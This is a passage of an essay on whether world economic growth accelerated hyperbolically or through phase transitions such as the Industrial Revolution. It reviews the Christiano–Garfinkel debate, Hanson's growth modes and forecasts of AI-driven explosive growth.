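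Christiano saw continuous acceleration after 1500, where the data are better, and thought three exponentials fit it terribly. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries needn't look like one exponential followed by another. He added that American crops such as maize and potatoes had spread to the Old World and boosted population at that time, and that most of the figures were still guesses.

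Another disagreement was over how to count time. Christiano expects growth to speed up once every few doublings of output, rather than once every so many years. A long stretch with little growth is then almost no evidence about whether growth accelerates, because it contains hardly any doublings. In Kremer's series, the population doubled about 7.3 times between 10,000 BC and 1700, and only 0.3 of those doublings came before 5000 BC. Counting by doublings makes the flat premodern centuries that Garfinkel relies on less important. But a regression weighted by doublings would also give only about 4% of its weight to the interval from 10,000 to 5000 BC, which did most to produce a positive b when he weighted by years.

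Christiano distrusted such regressions anyway because he thought they were too sensitive to noise. He preferred to compare growth late in the premodern period with growth over the whole stretch before it. If world population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate would have multiplied it by 5^(10,000/1,700), or about 13,000, over the ten thousand years before AD 1. With 170 million people alive in AD 1, that implies a population of only about 13,000 in 10,000 BC. Ancient population estimates are poor, but nobody thinks they are wrong by that much, so growth must have sped up.

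The argument is weaker than it looks, because raising a number to the sixth power magnifies any error in it. Christiano himself noted that if the population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, perhaps because the figure for AD 1 is too low, the implied earlier growth falls to about 100-fold. Kremer's figures give other answers again:

| Period taken as typical | Growth in that period | Implied growth, 10,000 BC to AD 1 |
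|---|---|---|
| AD 1–1700, Christiano's round number | 5-fold | 13,000-fold |
| AD 1–1700, Kremer's series | 3.6-fold | 1,800-fold |
| AD 1–1500, Kremer's series | 2.5-fold | 450-fold |
| AD 1–1500, Christiano's low case | 2-fold | 100-fold |
| AD 1–1000, Kremer's series | 1.6-fold | 85-fold |

In Kremer's series, the population grows 42.5-fold over those ten thousand years. Every row implies more growth than that, which suggests some acceleration, but in the last two rows the gap is within the plausible error of the ancient figures. The starting date also matters. Projecting Kremer's growth rate for AD 1–1700 back only to 5000 BC implies 43-fold growth, while the series shows 34-fold. A constant average growth rate fits those 6,700 years almost perfectly.

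Christiano provisionally accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to support his side. He thought this removed one data point for continuous acceleration and left everyone closer to their initial views, and his own had favoured continuous acceleration. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, which accompanies a series of essays that relied on the feedback loop between people and ideas, likewise calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

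### Rival curves

Other researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from much the same numbers. Birchenall found that three constant growth rates fit the record well: 0.0004% a year until 10,000 years ago, 0.05% from then until 300 years ago, and 0.7% since. At the middle rate, the population grows about 128-fold over the period, enough to take it from roughly 5 million to 600 million. The good fit proves little, though, because someone who chooses the rates and dates after seeing the data can match the start and end of each period.

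His regressions are more informative. Using data from a million years ago to 200 BC, he found hyperbolic growth with b at about 0.43, and the fitted curve reached infinity around AD 1300. When he extended the data to 1500, b fell to −0.03, and when he included modern data, it rose to 0.92. The early acceleration depends partly on Deevey's prehistoric figures, which have acceleration built in, but the fall in b is harder to dismiss. World population growth slowed between 200 BC and 1500, although under the hyperbolic theory a larger population should have made it faster.

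Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, argues that there was no stagnation before the Industrial Revolution and that the revolution had no effect on population growth. He fits one hyperbola to the years from 10,000 to 500 BC and another to those from AD 500 to 2015. In both, the growth rate is proportional to population, but the constant of proportionality is 6.5 times smaller in the second. The first curve would have reached infinity around 100 BC. Nielsen removes the break at the Industrial Revolution only by putting a larger one in antiquity, and two curves with different constants hardly describe a single stable process.

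For a fairer comparison, both sides would have to state their models in advance. In a 2022 online exchange, a defender of the hyperbolic model asked an advocate of phase transitions to write down a model that assigned probabilities to possible histories, using whatever data he trusted. The defender said that when he tried mixtures of exponentials himself, he needed completely different settings for each population, and that a mixture fitted up to one date predicted the following century badly.

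The advocate sketched a model with five parameters: one for how many doublings a phase of growth lasts, two for how much faster the next phase is, one for yearly noise, and one for how smoothly phases change. He conceded that the hyperbolic model might still assign a higher probability to history as a whole, but doubted that it would do well on the question he cared about, which was how likely world output is to grow more than eightfold in the next T years if it has just taken T years to double.

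The hypotheses differ on whether, after a doubling that takes T years, the next three doublings together take less than T years. On a smooth curve with b = 1, they always do. With Roodman's b of 0.55, they take almost 1.5 × T, so the answer is no except by chance. With phase transitions, the answer is yes only around a transition. The defender thought the answer had been yes at most once in history, and that this case was based on guesswork, while the advocate counted two cases. He put off writing a full model, so the exchange ended before anyone tested the hypotheses.

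## Did the Industrial Revolution change how growth works, and what follows for the future?

The population figures can't show whether growth was speeding up before the Industrial Revolution, so the choice between stable dynamics and a phase transition depends largely on what historians know about how people lived and worked. In an addendum to *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel gave five reasons for leaning toward a phase transition. He deliberately argued only one side there, but elsewhere in the thread he called the two views at least comparably plausible.

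### Why Britain?

As far as Garfinkel could tell, most prominent economic historians think the Industrial Revolution changed how growth works, and he knew of none who thought it had worked the same way before and after. He also admitted that their evidence is far from great and that they disagree about the causes.

Robert Allen's explanation of the Industrial Revolution, which Garfinkel summarised from memory, shows what a phase transition might look like. Expanding trade set off a boom in England, especially in textiles, that made wages unusually high. England also had very cheap coal, which people already burned instead of wood. Suppose a machine costs £50 a year to own and run and replaces five workers. If each worker earns £8 a year, the machine saves only £40 in wages and isn't worth building, but if each earns £15, it saves £75 and is worth building. A Malthusian economy keeps labour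 cheap, so nobody would profit from inventing machines, and even a huge population can go without them for centuries. In England, jobs in trade and manufacturing also encouraged people to learn to read and count. Invention eventually became profitable enough to sustain itself, and the new kind of growth spread to other countries.

This account fits the timing poorly, because growth was already rising after 1500 and coal mattered little before the nineteenth century. Garfinkel attributes the earlier rise mostly to wider trade and crops from the Americas, which helped bring England to the tipping point. Christiano replied that if growth had sped up greatly before the tipping point, he mostly wanted to understand and forecast that earlier acceleration.

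In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) estimated English productivity from 1250 to 1870, allowing for the way plagues raised wages by killing workers. They found no growth until about 1600. Kremer's model also predicts very little growth before 1600, so this finding need not mean that a new process started then. World population grew by 0.094% a year between 1000 and 1500, and in his simple model technology grows a third as fast. Over 350 years that comes to about 11%, which would be hard to tell from zero.

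Garfinkel also thinks the idea that growth dynamics were stable fits poorly with where the revolution happened. If more people mean more ideas, China was a likelier place for the breakthrough than Britain, since it was about as advanced and had something like 30 times as many people. Yet historians usually find negligible technological progress in China in the same period.

One commenter answered that the hyperbolic trend could hold for the world as a whole, even if Britain industrialised first by chance. The commenter added that the dates of later inventions such as electricity and the computer also look accidental, yet growth since the Industrial Revolution has been fairly steady. Christiano similarly said that random events can shift an industrial revolution by about 500 years on the scale of these models, so it hardly matters that Europe industrialised before China. He noted that China's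 population more than doubled between 1700 and 1800 and suspected that China would have industrialised soon after Europe.

Garfinkel attributed that surge to maize and potatoes, which Chinese farmers could grow on land unsuited to rice or wheat. By the estimates he cited, Chinese industry shrank by half between 1600 and 1840 and income per person fell by about a quarter. Christiano accepted that the surge looked like a blip, but still thought there was a good chance that China would have been innovating and growing rapidly again within another 500 years.

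Allowing for this much luck makes the hyperbolic model compatible with the British example, but also harder to test. Garfinkel reports that when Roodman reran his fitted model from 10,000 BC, growth took off before AD 1 in roughly a quarter of the runs. A model that allows such early takeoffs doesn't explain much about why the Industrial Revolution happened when it did.

### Does size matter after all?

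Kremer's best evidence for population's role comes from regions that had no contact with one another. Around the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from each other. If all of them started with similar technology, the regions with the most people should have advanced furthest by 1500, when Europeans renewed contact.

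The regions' population densities follow the expected order. The Old World was the most advanced and had about 5 people per square kilometre. The Americas, with farming and cities, had about 0.4, and Australia, where people still lived by foraging, had about 0.03. Tasmanians lacked some of the tools that mainland Australians used, and the people of Flinders Island died out.

This is good evidence that isolation and small populations hold technology back, but it comes from only five cases. Larger regions also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same ranking of regions. And someone who believes in a phase transition can accept all of this evidence, because it concerns which regions got ahead before 1500, not whether the same process later produced the Industrial Revolution.

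Differences in growth between modern countries suggest causes other than size. For much of its history, South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's, and Garfinkel blames the North's institutions. Kremer's model doesn't cover countries that can use each other's inventions, so the Korean case doesn't contradict it. Garfinkel argues that bad institutions can hold growth down for decades, and that every country may have faced a similar barrier before the Industrial Revolution. One weakness of the comparison is that South Korea could grow quickly by adopting technology from richer countries, while eighteenth-century Britain had no industrial country to copy.

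### Many causes, or one?

The sources of growth also changed. Garfinkel recalls reading in a history of the Chinese economy that growth between AD 200 and 1800 came largely from new crops, reclaimed land and better markets, and less from improved machines and farming methods. Modern growth depends heavily on science and technology.

Energy was another limit. Before fossil fuels, nearly all of it came from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned. Wind and water helped, but a waterwheel could only drive something right next to it. Land limited farming too, since twice as many workers with twice as many tools on the same fields don't harvest twice as much.

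In the thread, Garfinkel listed seven such differences between farming and industrial economies, including poor education, slow transport and hostility to commerce. Christiano thought the list weakened Garfinkel's case. He argued that if seven separate causes each raise growth at different times, total growth rises gradually. A sharp change would require them all to shift together, and that would need explaining. Garfinkel answered that we can know they changed together without knowing why, and that one change may set off another, as in Allen's account. Christiano is right that a long list doesn't by itself make a sudden change more likely. Whether the causes did change together is a question for historians, and Garfinkel's own timeline spreads them over about three centuries.

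Roodman objected that economists already count institutions and culture as part of "technology", because the term covers anything that affects how much a society gets from its resources. Larger populations may also improve institutions and culture faster, since more societies try out different arrangements and copy the ones that work. Garfinkel doubted that institutions develop by accumulating ideas in this way. Roodman's definition is also so broad that saying technology caused growth explains very little.

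Economists can also write down models with a phase transition. In one common type, farming needs land and industry doesn't. Industrial methods are at first too unproductive to be worth using, but technology slowly improves until they become profitable. Workers then move into industry, land stops limiting output, and growth rises even though technology never improved suddenly. Roodman lists more than a dozen papers from 1995 to 2004 that model the industrial revolution, most of them with two ways of producing things. Garfinkel doesn't believe any particular model, and cites them only to show that transitions are possible. Roodman objects that he has seen no simple set of equations that makes growth jump repeatedly, which a forecast of another jump would need.

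### If ideas get harder to find

An estimate that Roodman cites, from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on American research, shows how newer data could leave Kremer's model without hyperbolic growth, as Garfinkel warned. In Kremer's general equation for ideas, it amounts to setting c, the exponent on existing technology, at −2.1, so every 1% gain in technology raises the number of researchers needed for the next one by about 3%. If the flow of ideas is proportional to population, the Malthusian step makes population growth proportional to population raised to the power

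1 − (land's share of output) × (1 − c)

If land's share is one third, the power is 1 − 3.1/3, or about −0.03, and growth doesn't accelerate. If land's share is one fifth, the power is 0.38 and growth is hyperbolic again. The prediction therefore depends as much on the importance of land as on the difficulty of research, and it requires applying twentieth-century American data to ancient farmers.

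Roodman's answer is that returns to research can fall while returns to everything together still rise. In his model, output pays for research, machines, people and education. If all of these double and technology doubles too, output more than doubles, which leaves more to reinvest. He calculates that constant output is then unstable, so the economy eventually takes off or collapses, unless his measure of returns to research is below −9. He puts the American figure at about −3. (This differs from −2.1 because his model measures research by the money spent on it.)

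However, Roodman assumes a natural resource share of only one tenth. Using Kremer's one third in the same formula raises the threshold from −9 to −2, so −3 now falls below it. Roodman's reply is therefore stronger for a future economy that depends little on land than for the farming societies whose growth Kremer was trying to explain.

### Hanson's growth modes

A phase transition could mean that growth will stay at its modern rate or that it will jump again. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, explored the second possibility in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000). The paper described two million years of world output as a few long periods of exponential growth, which Hanson called growth modes.

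The simplest version adds the modes together. Suppose an old sector grows by 0.1% a year and a new one by 2%, and the new one starts as 1% of the economy. Neither rate ever changes, but the growth of the whole economy does:

| Years from start | New sector's share | Growth of whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.12% |
| 100 | 6% | 0.22% |
| 200 | 31% | 0.7% |
| 300 | 75% | 1.5% |
| 400 | 95% | 1.9% |

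Anyone who saw only the total would see growth accelerating for centuries and might extrapolate it to infinity, although it can never pass 2%.

Hanson preferred a version in which modes can help or replace each other. If x and y are the output of the old and new modes, total output is

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is ordinary addition. The switch is sharper when a is higher and very gradual when a is near 0. He estimated a at 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, which compete for land, and at 0.094 for the change from farming to industry.

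| Mode | Doubling time | Starts to dominate | Speed compared with previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 150 times (compared with the growth of animal brains) |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 140 times |

If the next mode is faster than industry by one of these factors, world output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson's estimates of when it might begin are much less precise. If industry lasted as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting give dates between 2067 and 2120.

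Hanson's model had an average error of under 2%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, but it has more adjustable parameters. The early data are also poor. He took the figures after 10,000 BC from De Long and replaced the older ones with estimates based partly on genetics, but those estimates may not reflect how many people were alive. His forecast of the next growth mode's speed rests on just three ratios, one of which compares economic output with the size of animal brains.

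Hanson's preferred version has also done badly since he published it. For 2020, when the old and new modes should contribute equally, the formula gives growth of about 5.5% a year, halfway between their rates. According to Roodman, output doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average growth rate of 3.7% a year. Hanson's simple sum of modes did better in his own test. Fitted only to data up to 1900, it predicted 35-fold growth over the next century, and actual growth was 37-fold. That version gives a much wider range for the next doubling time, from under three weeks to four years.

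Garfinkel calls Hanson's model the neatest alternative to hyperbolic growth. Roodman takes it to show that rejecting hyperbolic growth needn't remove the singularity. If each growth mode is faster than the last by one of Hanson's factors, the mode after next would double output in roughly one to three hours, and later modes would be faster still. Roodman also objects that, taken literally, the model implies that the beginnings of every economic revolution already existed two million years ago, growing too slowly to notice. Hanson suggests a more natural mechanism, in which a new mode becomes possible only once the economy is large enough. The economy's size would then matter in his account too, but only at the transitions.

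### Will growth jump again?

Garfinkel conceded that a phase transition does not guarantee stable growth afterward. If growth has jumped twice, with farming and with industry, he thought the chance of at least one more jump should be above 50%, though lower than a hyperbolic model would imply.

This estimate has no time limit, and setting one brings back the disagreement about how to count time. If we treat the jumps as random events, two in 12,000 years imply a chance of about 2% that another will occur in any given century. But Hanson's hunting and farming modes lasted for an average of about eight doublings of output, and at present rates output doubles about five times a century. Counting by doublings therefore gives a chance of roughly 45%. Two events are too few to show which method is better.

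Garfinkel remained doubtful about extrapolating a curve. When something's growth rate has recently risen a lot, a hyperbola will often be the simplest formula that fits, but he expected such cases to turn out more often to be one-off changes. Christiano thought historical extrapolation had only ever supported "maybe, maybe not", and would have thought so even if Garfinkel had been right on every point they disputed. He still considered this conclusion important because many people assume that the future will resemble the recent past, and it led him to look at what is happening in technology.

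The slowdown since the 1960s is a more direct problem for anyone expecting acceleration. World output grew by about 6% in 1965. Output has since doubled three times, but its growth rate has fallen to just over 3%. With Roodman's exponent of 0.55, three doublings should have roughly tripled the growth rate, to about 19%. Earlier in history, growth was usually faster after three doublings than before them. Christiano agreed that decades of stagnation should raise the estimated chance of further stagnation.

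Some economists question whether modern growth is even exponential. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, found that productivity rises by a constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, reached the same conclusion even when they started by assuming it was unlikely. Philippon's model represents the distant past as a series of straight lines whose slope changes from one period to the next, which resembles a phase transition more than a hyperbola. But both papers concern productivity, and total output also depends on the number of workers and machines.

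Kremer's theory can explain why growth stopped accelerating once richer families had fewer children. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by a colleague of Roodman's, argues that when ideas get harder to find, growth stays constant only if the population keeps growing exponentially. The same models predict acceleration if extra output produces extra people. The slowdown is therefore strong evidence against simply extending the old curve, but much weaker evidence against the feedback loop that may have produced it.

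Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy examines whether AI could restore that loop by taking over nearly all production and research. Davidson concludes that growth above 30% a year by 2100 is plausible but far from certain, partly because a few tasks that resist automation could hold back everything else. He also considers stagnation plausible, since slower population growth may mean fewer new researchers. In a survey he cites, every expert thought it 90% likely that average growth in income per person would stay below 5% a year until 2100, though the survey didn't ask about advanced AI.

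Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, responded to Garfinkel by separating the theory that AI could cause explosive growth from the historical record. He said that if history turned out to be a series of growth modes, his conclusions would still look about right, though the arguments for them would be somewhat weaker. The theory doesn't depend on ancient population figures, and Hanson's modes also suggest a dramatic acceleration this century. Karnofsky admits there is no strong reason to expect the modes to follow a regular pattern. He needs only the weaker claim that growth has changed greatly before, so a forecast of another change doesn't require extraordinary evidence.
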